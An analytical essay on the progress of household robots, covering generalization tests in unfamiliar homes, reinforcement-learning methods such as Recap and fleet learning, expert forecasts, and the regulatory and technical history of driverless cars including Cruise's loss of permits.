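Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) described the biggest challenge in robotics as generalization, or doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Physical Intelligence's models, like Figure's, are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in words and produce the robot's movements. Developers first train such a model on a broad collection of data (pretraining), then on particular tasks.

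Researchers at Sunday measured how much pretraining matters by pretraining versions of their model on different amounts of data from people who did chores while wearing sensor gloves. They then gave each version the same extra training in folding and compared its success in the settings where they had collected the extra data with its success in new settings with new objects.

| Share of the pretraining data | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
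|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows why robot videos mislead people. The version without pretraining would have looked nearly finished to anyone watching it in its own lab, but it failed six times out of seven elsewhere. The bottom row is less conclusive than it looks because each figure comes from only 50 attempts. By the 3/n rule, 50 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

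In September 2026, Figure ran a harder test in 30 unfamiliar homes that it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video of the robots working there. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

Figure's robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, and the company collected no data in the rented homes, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from Tencent's technology news service. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those chores. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Any safety intervention by a person also counted as failure.

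The robots succeeded 67% of the time at making beds and 40% of the time at tidying toys, according to Hart (2026) in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. The all-or-nothing rule partly explains the low score for toys. A robot that handles each toy correctly 94% of the time will clear a room of 14 toys only about four times in ten. A parent would probably tolerate one toy left on the carpet, which the test counts as a failure, but might not tolerate a robot that fails to make the bed one day in three.

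Figure compared its new model with the previous one, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it would be tested. The new model achieved a similar success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. The older model must therefore also have failed often, even in a familiar place, so unfamiliar homes were only part of the problem.

These results can't be compared directly with Sunday's. Sunday tested its robot on one chore and counted single garments, whereas Figure counted whole chores, and its robots had to walk around furniture, bend down and search for things. But both companies found that broad pretraining on human behavior greatly improved performance in unfamiliar homes, and this is the best evidence that skill will keep improving.

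### Which grades have changed

Sunday put its robot Memo into homes in the autumn of 2026. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, a Chinese report from December, describes a trial in 20 households that Sunday chose from its waiting list. Over several weeks, Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 jobs. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time and had no hardware failures.

Epoch's grade for laundry is now out of date. Robots fold clothes in the real world within a narrow range of work, which meets Epoch's definition of a pilot deployment. The grade should rise only for everyday clothes, since the trial gives little evidence about sheets.

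Memo's home trial also counts against the strong form of the claim that public acceptance sets the date, because it began within months of Sunday's July results. This evidence is weak, because the families volunteered and people at Sunday could still take control of the robot. But Sunday says Memo is not yet on general sale because the company first wants to build the lessons of the trial into the production version, and it does not mention regulators or insurers.

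Tidying should keep the grade Epoch gave it. Epoch had seen no evidence that Figure's tidying skills worked in new places, and the test in 30 homes has now provided some. But a robot that succeeds 40% of the time is hardly reasonably reliable, so the grade looks generous.

The evidence does not yet justify raising the grades for kitchens, trash, plants or cooking. Memo had already cleared tables and loaded a dishwasher before the autumn trial, but Sunday gave it only laundry to do in the 20 homes, probably because the company did not yet trust it to handle strangers' glasses. Sunday says the same model is also learning to vacuum, put away toys and make coffee, but it has not yet tested those skills to the standard it used for folding.

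Other companies' best-known results come mostly from staged or familiar settings. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, but it uses Figure's older model, which learned from data collected where the robots would work. Epoch thought 1X's demonstration of its NEO humanoid watering plants did not look autonomous. A Google DeepMind robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task, after 2,000 human demonstrations, and in 40% of attempts at a messy version, after 3,000. DeepMind did not show it lacing other shoes. Generalist AI trains its models on a large dataset of robots' real-world interactions, but none of Epoch's household grades relied on its work.

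Physical Intelligence's robots have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen. But in the company's "Robot Olympics" of December 2025, a set of very difficult handling tasks such as opening a lock with a key, the robots succeeded about 52% of the time, and the company did not show them opening unfamiliar locks. In March 2026 the company added short-term and long-term memory to its models, which let robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, invites other companies to upload their own data and adapt its latest models to each application. Customers would have little need for this service if the models could already do any chore in any building.

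### From a success rate to months alone in a house

A household that leaves a robot unsupervised for months needs to know how often something will go wrong. Success rates are only partly useful for this because companies measure success differently.

Memo's 99.1% success rate is per garment, so a family that folds 50 garments a week would see about 23 failures a year, or roughly one every two weeks. That is tolerable for laundry. A robot that cooked dinner every night with the same reliability would fail at about three dinners a year, and one of those failures might be leaving a burner on.

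The 99.8% from the autumn trial is a share of working time, so it gives little indication of how many folds went wrong and doesn't show how often somebody stepped in. At the pace Sunday measured in July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, so remote operators were in control for about nine minutes in total. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, which means there were at least three. That is a very good record, but the robot had people on call.

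The 72-hour trial was also short. Under the 3/n rule, zero hardware failures in 72 hours rules out only rates above about one failure per 24 hours of work. A family that gave Memo two loads of 15 garments a week would take about five months to reach 24 hours. The result is therefore consistent with both a robot that almost never breaks down and one that breaks down twice a year.

The number of homes matters as well as the number of hours. Even if Memo had worked perfectly in all 20 homes, as many as one home in seven could still contain something it can't handle, such as a bed too close to the wall, because a sample of 20 might by chance include none of those homes. Homes on a startup's waiting list may also be tidier or larger than most, and their residents more patient with gadgets.

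In tests, the chore is also set up in advance. Sunday's trials started with clothes in a pile or a basket on or near the bed, and Figure's staff set out the toys before each attempt. A robot in a family's home has to find the laundry, notice that some of it is still damp, and decide what to do when the dog is asleep on the bed. Liu Shaoshan told the *People's Daily* overseas edition that the biggest challenge is to keep completing tasks safely and reliably as a home changes, rather than to perform any single action. The newspaper's reporter saw a small example at the Wuzhen fair, where a robot dog meant to find lost objects couldn't demonstrate this because too many people were walking around.

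Epoch found that developers had done little testing of how robots handle changing conditions, such as a nearly full dishwasher instead of an empty one or dried egg instead of fresh, even for chores that robots do well. A family's kitchen changes in these ways every day, so a robot could pass a test in 30 unfamiliar kitchens and still struggle by the end of a month in one of them.

### When experts expect more

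In September 2025, Levine gave a median estimate of five years for a robot that can run a house, meaning he thought it as likely as not to take longer. That points to about 2030 and is the most specific of the optimistic forecasts. It is mainly a forecast about skill, although his reasoning assumes that households will tolerate minor mistakes while the robots learn.

Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects a somewhat longer wait. In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues quoted him on how far away robots in our daily lives are. Three years earlier he would have said "Probably not in my lifetime", and two years earlier perhaps ten years. He now expects it to take between five and ten years. Rachman and colleagues concluded that this meant 2036 at the latest, but that treats his estimate as a deadline. A forecast that has changed so much in three years could easily change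 again. Tan did not say whether his range includes time for people to accept the robots, and Rachman and colleagues introduced it with a discussion of reliability.

Company founders are even more hopeful. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, as saying that the company's new model will greatly shorten the wait for autonomous home robots and that 2026 could be a turning point. Zhao was selling the product, but he got it into 20 homes that autumn. The Chinese industry forecast of three to five years is for much less capable robots, and the article reporting it lists social trust among the hurdles.

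Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, is the best-known sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, including some for a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. These dates cover only moving around a home, not doing chores. He also expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

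Brooks's predicted dates have held up fairly well. Figure's robots moved through 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026, the earliest year he thought a demonstration possible, though the published results do not mention stairs. Sunday's robot, Memo, may be a greater challenge to his view of robot hands, because it folds clothes better than one would expect four years before his earliest date. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that robots will not learn to handle objects finely from videos of people, because hands depend on touch, which video does not record. Sunday's gloves carry sensors, so Memo's success does not contradict this argument.

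Brooks considers price and safety as well as skill. He gives separate dates for expensive and affordable products, and in the 2025 essay he advised people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking humanoid in case it fell. On his account, a robot could be good at chores and still be unsafe around children.

In a 2023 survey published in *PLOS ONE*, Vili Lehdonvirta, Lulu Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 kinds of housework and care could be automated. The average answer was 39% within ten years, or by about 2033. The experts thought grocery shopping would be the easiest to automate, at 59%, and physical childcare the hardest, at 21%.

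The survey covered how much housework could be automated, not how much of it families would hand over. Automation also doesn't have to involve a household robot, since online ordering can remove much of the work of grocery shopping without any machine entering the house. An expert could therefore expect 39% of housework to be automatable by 2033 and still expect general-purpose robots to do almost none of it.

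The Japanese men in the survey were also notably more pessimistic about automating housework than the other experts. Lehdonvirta and colleagues linked this to the unequal division of housework in Japanese homes. If they are right, experts' forecasts of when housework will be automated depend partly on how much of it they do themselves.

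## Experiments on robots that learn from their mistakes

Levine expects household robots to improve quickly once people use them. Experiments published since November 2025 show that robots can learn from their own mistakes, and on some difficult tasks several hundred attempts halved the failure rate. But the robots practised at fixed workstations, with staff to judge each attempt and tidy up after it.

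### Why one error leaves a robot lost

Most robots begin by copying people. An operator steers the robot's arms through a task many times, and the model learns to produce the movement the operator made when the cameras showed a similar scene. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a plain-language account of the company's research, explains that a robot trained only this way can easily reach a 50% success rate but rarely becomes reliable. For example, it might grip a shirt slightly too far from the collar, leaving the shirt in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. The robot then has nothing similar to copy, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

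The ability to recover from mistakes matters more as chores get longer. Suppose a chore takes T movements, the robot slips on each one with a small probability ε, and it stays lost after its first slip. That slip spoils the rest of the chore, which is about half of it on average, so the expected number of spoiled movements is about εT²/2. If the robot could recover at once, the number would be only εT. With 100 movements and one slip per 1,000, that is about five spoiled movements compared with 0.1. Doubling the length of the chore quadruples the expected number of spoiled movements for a robot that stays lost, but only doubles it for one that recovers at once.

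Robots rarely learn to recover from mistakes by training on demonstrations, because a skilled demonstrator doesn't make the mistakes a robot makes. They learn this from corrections, in which an expert watches the robot work, takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong, fixes the problem and hands back control. The model then trains on the recording, which includes what to do in a situation the robot got itself into.

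*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports tests of two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot on five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger, putting screws into a stool and packing a phone into its box. Models trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 36% of attempts on average, and corrections raised this to 81%. However, corrections collected on a single robot sometimes worsened performance on the three hardest tasks. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

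Corrections also depend on the person giving them, who has to notice a mistake in time and then steer the robot well. They work best on obvious mistakes and do little to make a robot faster or smoother.

### Recap, step by step

Physical Intelligence added practice to its robots' training. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Recap, which uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from how its attempts turn out.

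The company first trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then added demonstrations of the one task it wanted the robot to master.

Next, the robot tried the task by itself. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure and set up the next one. In some attempts, an expert took over to correct mistakes.

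The hard part of learning from mistakes is working out which movement caused the result. If a robot grips the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle, it fails only later, when the holder won't fit into the machine. A robot that learned to copy everything it had done would repeat the bad grip.

Recap therefore trains a second model, called a value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is finished. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. If the value function is accurate, the predicted number rises as soon as the robot grips the holder badly, before anything has visibly failed.

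The researchers used these predictions to score each movement. Let V be the predicted number of remaining steps with a minus sign in front. The score, called the advantage, compares V now with V 50 steps later, which is about one second:

A = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50.

Suppose the model predicts 1,000 remaining steps. If 50 steps later it predicts 900, A = −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, so the robot has gained about a second. If it predicts 1,100 instead, A = −150, and the robot has lost about three seconds.

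The researchers labeled movements that scored above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". On most tasks, they set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice counted as positive. They labeled every human correction as positive, assuming that experts correct well. They then retrained the robot's model on all the labeled data, including the bad movements. When the robot works, its instructions always include the positive label, so it favors the kind of movement that made progress.

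Recap is unusual in keeping the bad movements. Amin and colleagues also tried two other methods on the T-shirt task, using the same practice data. One is a standard method that gives poor movements much less weight, and the other adjusts the model in small steps towards actions that scored well. Both completed far fewer folds per hour than Recap.

### What the practice bought

The fairest comparison is with the same model trained only on demonstrations, because the robots and tasks were identical. The researchers measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

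| Task | Time allowed | Practice attempts | Change from demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up by 50%; success above 90% |
| Folding mixed laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
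| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Assembling and labeling a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after the first round, then reached double |

These are large gains for modest effort. The espresso practice took at most about 47 robot-hours, counting every attempt as the full 200 seconds. The company then ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight. Another robot folded clothes it had never seen, in a new home, for more than two hours.

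Removing one particular mistake took more effort. In a separate test, a robot often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time, but the test covered only one shirt in one starting position. A company could put in this much effort to fix a mistake that thousands of customers see every week, but not to fix every rare one.

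Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, who both worked on Recap, think this kind of learning addresses the main obstacle to useful robots. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, they say that limited intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robotics back. Recap is good evidence for this on its four tasks, since the same arms performed much better after retraining.

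Later work may reduce the practice robots need. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a technique that improves throughput on precise tasks with only a few hours of data. *π0.7* (2026) introduced a general model that the company says performs a wide range of tasks as well as models specialized for each. If that is also true in ordinary kitchens, a robot might need little practice on each new chore.

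### Fleets that share their experience

A data flywheel needs many robots to supply data to one model. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AgiBot robots that shared a model for eight tasks, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea and packing shoes. Trained only on demonstrations, the model scored 0.76 on average. After the researchers also trained it on stored recordings of people and robots, including failed attempts, it scored 0.88. Four hours of live practice, or about 60 robot-hours, then raised the score to 0.95.

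More than half of the improvement came before the live practice began. The practice then removed more than half of the remaining shortfall, which is impressive for one afternoon. It helped most on the long tasks, which take three to five minutes, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.91. A version that learned mainly from corrections and successful attempts reached only 0.73 on those tasks, and on the tea task it did worse than with demonstrations alone.

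The scores on long tasks give partial credit for each step, so 0.91 does not mean that the robot made tea successfully 91% of the time. In a six-step task, it would finish every step only 57% of the time if each lost point came from a complete, independent failure, but it would always finish if the lost points came only from small blemishes or single retries.

After the correction stage, the robots in the AgiBot experiments on flowers, stools and phones learned without the expert, using only their own attempts, which people marked as successes or failures. When a robot failed, the software searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments that resembled the last few seconds before the failure, and the model trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done there. The model never copied movements from failed attempts.

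Average success across the five tasks rose from 81% to 97.3%. The researchers tested each model on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement was not limited to the robots that had practised. The robots also did better on every task than the people who operated them remotely, by 17 percentage points on average, which would be unlikely if they had only copied those people.

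The same study shows that experience doesn't automatically help. On phone packing, the model started at 79.2%. When 16 robots practised and the model trained on their successes at random, without the search for similar moments, it fell to 64.2%. With only eight robots, the full method left the model worse on phones and stools than at the start. The researchers' own version of Recap, run for one round, reached 75%, also below the starting point. This is weak evidence against Recap, because rivals ran it and its inventors also saw throughput on boxes fall after one round. But a company that sells a few dozen robots cannot assume that their experience will make them better.

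These results give a first estimate of b, the exponent that sets how fast errors fall with experience in the simple model of the loop. Each robot practised for the same time, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much experience as 16. Failures on phone packing fell from 16 in 120 trials to 2 in 120, an eightfold drop. This gives

b = ln 8 / ln 6 ≈ 1.16,

so halving the error would take less than twice the experience, far less than the model assumed.

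Two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The true failure rate could be about 6%, which would make b about 0.45. More importantly, the robots packed only one kind of box. I would be surprised if b were as high in homes, where the objects differ from family to family.

The largest run also required a lot of human labor. In one working day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts while operators marked the results, reset the scenes and watched for danger. The robots had 30 faults in 660 robot-hours, or about one every 22 hours. A household robot that worked four hours a day and failed as often would need attention every five or six days. Most of the faults came from computers or the network, but nine were in the robots' hardware, such as joints and batteries.

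### Robots with paying customers

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models commercially. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses.

Weave measured autonomy as a share of total time. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts it at 92%, which leaves about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day for Weave's remote specialists. They step in to make a garment's fold presentable, so their interventions usually correct untidy work rather than prevent danger. Ultra reported 96.4% autonomy over a full shift but did not define the figure. If it is also a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes in eight hours.

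Weave reports the best commercial evidence that data from working robots can improve later models. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in its model's pretraining, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. Ultra also uses its interventions as training data for its next model. However, both companies sell robots and measured their own performance, and Weave did not state how many loads it counted.

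Their figures can't be compared directly with those from the tests in homes. Weave counted help with untidy folds, whereas Figure counted an attempt as failed if a person stepped in for safety. Still, Sunday's Memo needed remote control for only 0.2% of its working time in 20 homes that autumn, so robots' need for human help with laundry seems to be falling fast.

Remote help is affordable if each person can cover many robots. If calls never overlapped, one specialist could look after about 12 robots at Weave's rate or 28 at Ultra's. A robot working in a shop or folding a shirt in a bedroom can wait a few minutes for help, but one holding a pan of hot oil can't.

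### Mistakes that the practice did not include

Few errors in these experiments could have hurt anyone. Typical failures were a crooked fold, a box that took too long or a phone in the wrong slot. Some tasks involved hot water or sliced fruit, but trained staff were watching and no toddlers were nearby.

The learning methods also have no separate measure of danger. Recap's score counts time, so a movement that saved a second at a slight risk of scalding someone would count as progress, unless a scald happened during practice and somebody marked the attempt as a failure, which is unlikely if scalds are rare. By the 3/n rule, even 843 espresso attempts without a scald would rule out only scald rates above about one in 280. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety either.

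These experiments therefore support only half of Levine's argument, since none of them tested whether practice makes severe mistakes rarer.

### What changes in a home

Homes offer far fewer repetitions. A couple who drank two espressos a day between them would take about 14 months to give a robot the 843 attempts it had in Physical Intelligence's experiment. A thousand such couples could supply them in half a day, but only if their robots pooled their recordings.

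Pooling cannteach a robot everything about a particular home. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) gives the example of someone who stays home sick for a week and leaves a laptop, usually kept in a backpack, open on a bedroom desk. The robot has to learn the new place without forgetting the old one, because the person will recover. The researchers found that keeping past sightings available helped the robot search. But those sightings can also reveal when the laptop's owner was ill.

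A robot also can't learn what a family wants by practising. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a home robot has to interpret requests, decide where each item belongs and respond to interruptions, and that remote operators now supply much of this judgment. There is one right way to pack a phone, so an operator can quickly mark an attempt as right or wrong, but members of a family may disagree about whether the blue cup belongs with the mugs or the camping gear.

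*Beyond Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot running continuously in a home may capture sensitive information through its cameras and microphones, and suggests collecting less data and processing it on the robot. Both measures would protect families but leave the fleet with less to learn from. In the AgiBot study, the recording of one phone-packing attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, and the robots sent it to remote computers over a dedicated link. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes to send the same file, about three times as long as the attempt.

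Families may not object as much as this suggests. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports that people who had a reminder robot in their homes for a short time were not overly worried about privacy. Some thought it no worse than the smart devices they already owned, and some were reassured that it stayed within a set area. One participant, who handled sensitive client information at home, switched the robot to privacy mode during the day. These results are only mildly encouraging, because a robot that does chores has to go into bedrooms and bathrooms.

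In every experiment here, paid or volunteer helpers also had to judge the robot's attempts and put things back for another try. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a study of whether care providers with no robotics background can teach a robot household tasks they choose themselves. The researchers planned to train the care providers first and give them feedback as they taught, which suggests how much support such teachers need.

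A customer who paid $20,000 for a robot to do the laundry has not agreed to grade its work. The company could have its own staff grade the robot from recordings, but then strangers would see inside the customer's bedroom. Either way, the robot would improve only as fast as families allowed. The owner can accept these terms when buying the robot, but a babysitter or visiting friend would be recorded without having agreed.

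## What delayed driverless cars

Household robots have worked in strangers' homes for only a few months, but companies have had driverless cars on public roads since 2009. For about the first decade, the cars were not good enough to drive empty, even in states that would have let them. After that, which cities got a service depended partly on where it was allowed, and companies survived or failed depending on their funding. Throughout, most Americans told pollsters they were afraid of driverless cars, but this seems to have delayed the service very little.

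### The record from 2009 to 2026

In the table, a delay is technical if the law let cars drive empty but they still needed a person at the wheel, or if the cars failed in use. It is regulatory if a car lacked permission for something it could already do, social if public opposition stopped the cars, and financial if an owner stopped paying.

| Date | What happened | Main cause of delay | Ground for the label |
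|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | Google's cars, later Waymo's, drove with staff on board until Waymo began tests with an empty driver's seat in Chandler, Arizona | Technical | Arizona welcomed tests, but the cars still needed people to take over |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona | Technical | Uber's software failed to predict her path |
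| December 2018 to October 2020 | Waymo sold rides near Phoenix, mostly with staff at the wheel, then opened a driverless service to the public | Technical, then the pandemic | Arizona had explicitly allowed empty driver's seats since March 2018 |
| 2018–2022 | Waymo got California's first permit for driverless tests, but carried no driverless passengers in San Francisco until 2022 | Mostly technical | It already had the testing permit |
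| June 2022 to August 2023 | California let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides at night, then let Cruise and Waymo charge at all hours | Regulatory | The cars were already driving the same streets |
| October 2022 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI | Financial | Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars were still a long way off |
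| October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after an accident | Regulatory, after a technical failure | The state judged the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis | Financial | It cited the time and money needed, and growing competition |
| December 2025 | Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses | Technical, with little delay | Waymo updated the software and kept the service running |
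| 2025 to early 2026 | Waymo could not run empty cars in New York, Boston or Washington | Regulatory | The same cars carried passengers elsewhere |

In Tempe, Uber's car had enough time to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each new label it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software then held back its braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the employee at the wheel was watching a phone.

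In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The governor barred Uber from testing in the state eight days later, which ended its work there, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Several other companies paused their tests. Waymo, Uber's main rival, continued in neighboring Chandler without visible delay and began selling rides there that December.

No row in the table is labelled "social", but opponents did try to stop the cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and in February 2024 a crowd burned an empty Waymo taxi in Chinatown. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that protests in Los Angeles reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025. Passengers came back, and by September 2026 Waymo was giving 50% more rides in California than a year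 earlier.

### The same car under different rules

Comparing places where the same car faces different laws helps separate permission from technical ability. In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). New York State still required a licensed person in the driver's seat, and New York City had let Waymo test up to eight cars on those terms since August 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later for lack of support in the legislature.

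Waymo had announced that it would start service in Washington in 2026, but the city had not passed rules for cars with nobody at the wheel. In Boston, city councillors had proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car.

The law was the most immediate obstacle in these three cities, but snow may have been another. All three get it, while the cities in Waymo's crash comparison have no significant snowfall, according to its safety page. Waymo's cars might have needed more work before they could serve Boston in January. A better test began in September 2026, when Waymo opened to riders in Denver (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), which also gets snow.

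Waymo's own timetable probably affected when its San Diego service opened as much as the state permit did. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, approved Waymo's expansion there in mid-August 2026, and Waymo began opening the service to riders about two weeks later. But it opened in Denver and Tampa at the same time, and Florida had allowed driverless cars since 2019. The California approval also increased the number of counties in the state where Waymo may operate from five to 18. The company said it would expand into them gradually, so it now has permission to operate in parts of the state where it does not yet offer the service.

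Places that permitted the cars early often waited years for them.

| Place | Law allowed cars with nobody at the wheel | First driverless rides for the public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018, by explicit order | October 2020, Waymo near Phoenix | 2.5 years |
| Texas | September 2017 | Late 2022, Cruise in Austin | About 5 years |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026, Waymo in Miami | 6.5 years |
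| Germany | July 2021 | None by 2025, when test cars still had safety staff | More than 4 years |

These waits reflect fleet size as well as technical ability, since a company with a few hundred cars cannot open everywhere at once. Arizona's figure is the most informative because Waymo already had cars and staff there and still took two and a half years. When Tesla began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, though Texas law did not require one. Elon Musk had predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year.

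Other countries show both kinds of delay. Britain passed a law for driverless cars in 2024 but planned to bring it fully into force only in 2027, though it allowed pilot services sooner. Waymo plans to operate in London and Tokyo, and *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (Browning, 2026) adds Singapore to the list. In each place, engineers also have to prepare the cars for unfamiliar roads and for driving on the left.

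Local objections do not always become rules. In Austin, the school district reported that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses about 20 times, and asked the company to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo declined, and the district could not force it to comply because Texas law gives the power to regulate driverless cars to the state.

### How Cruise lost its permits

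In August 2023 California let Waymo and its closest rival, Cruise, charge for rides at any hour across San Francisco, over the city's objections. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the curb, as it would after a minor crash. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it, and she suffered severe injuries.

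Cruise met the Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it because they expected the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

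The department suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, since a car that drags an injured person has a dangerous fault. But Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars within about five weeks of the accident to correct that fault with new software. Regaining the regulators' trust was harder, because they now had reason to doubt whatever Cruise told them about the next version.

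The accident alone is poor evidence that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Human drivers would have had about one crash causing serious injury or death over that distance, based on Waymo's estimate of crash rates in the cities it serves. Nobody outside Cruise can make a proper comparison because the company did not publish its mileage in enough detail.

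Waymo had driven about 7 million driverless miles by the end of October 2023, a total similar to Cruise's. By the end of 2024 Waymo had about 50 million, and Cruise had added none. Cruise could still study its recordings, run simulations and, from spring 2024, drive a few cars with staff at the wheel. It learned something about perception and steering this way, but much less about how an empty car performs when nobody is ready to take over.

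Permits were the immediate obstacle to Cruise's return, but General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed. The fines for Cruise's misleading or incomplete reports came to only about $2.1 million across three settlements.

Waymo handled a less serious accident differently. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted the federal road safety agency the same day. The agency opened an investigation, and Waymo kept its permits. Because the injuries were so much milder, it is hard to tell whether candor helped Waymo, but the case does show that a company can keep operating after one of its cars injures someone.

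### How large Waymo's service is

In February 2023, 14 years after it began as a Google project, Waymo reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023). Waymo says its cars now drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they take little more than two days to cover the distance Google's test fleet drove between 2009 and 2015.

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026. It had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

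Ridership has grown less smoothly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that Waymo would probably reach a million by early 2026 at that pace. In February 2026, Waymo provided a little over 400,000 rides a week. California accounted for about 357,000 a week in September.

Hubbard found that rides in California fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while miles driven rose by 18%. Nearly half of those miles had no rider on board. One possible reason is that Waymo added cars faster than demand grew. Another is that it stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. If the first explanation is right, demand is becoming a limit in a state where the cars are able and allowed to operate.

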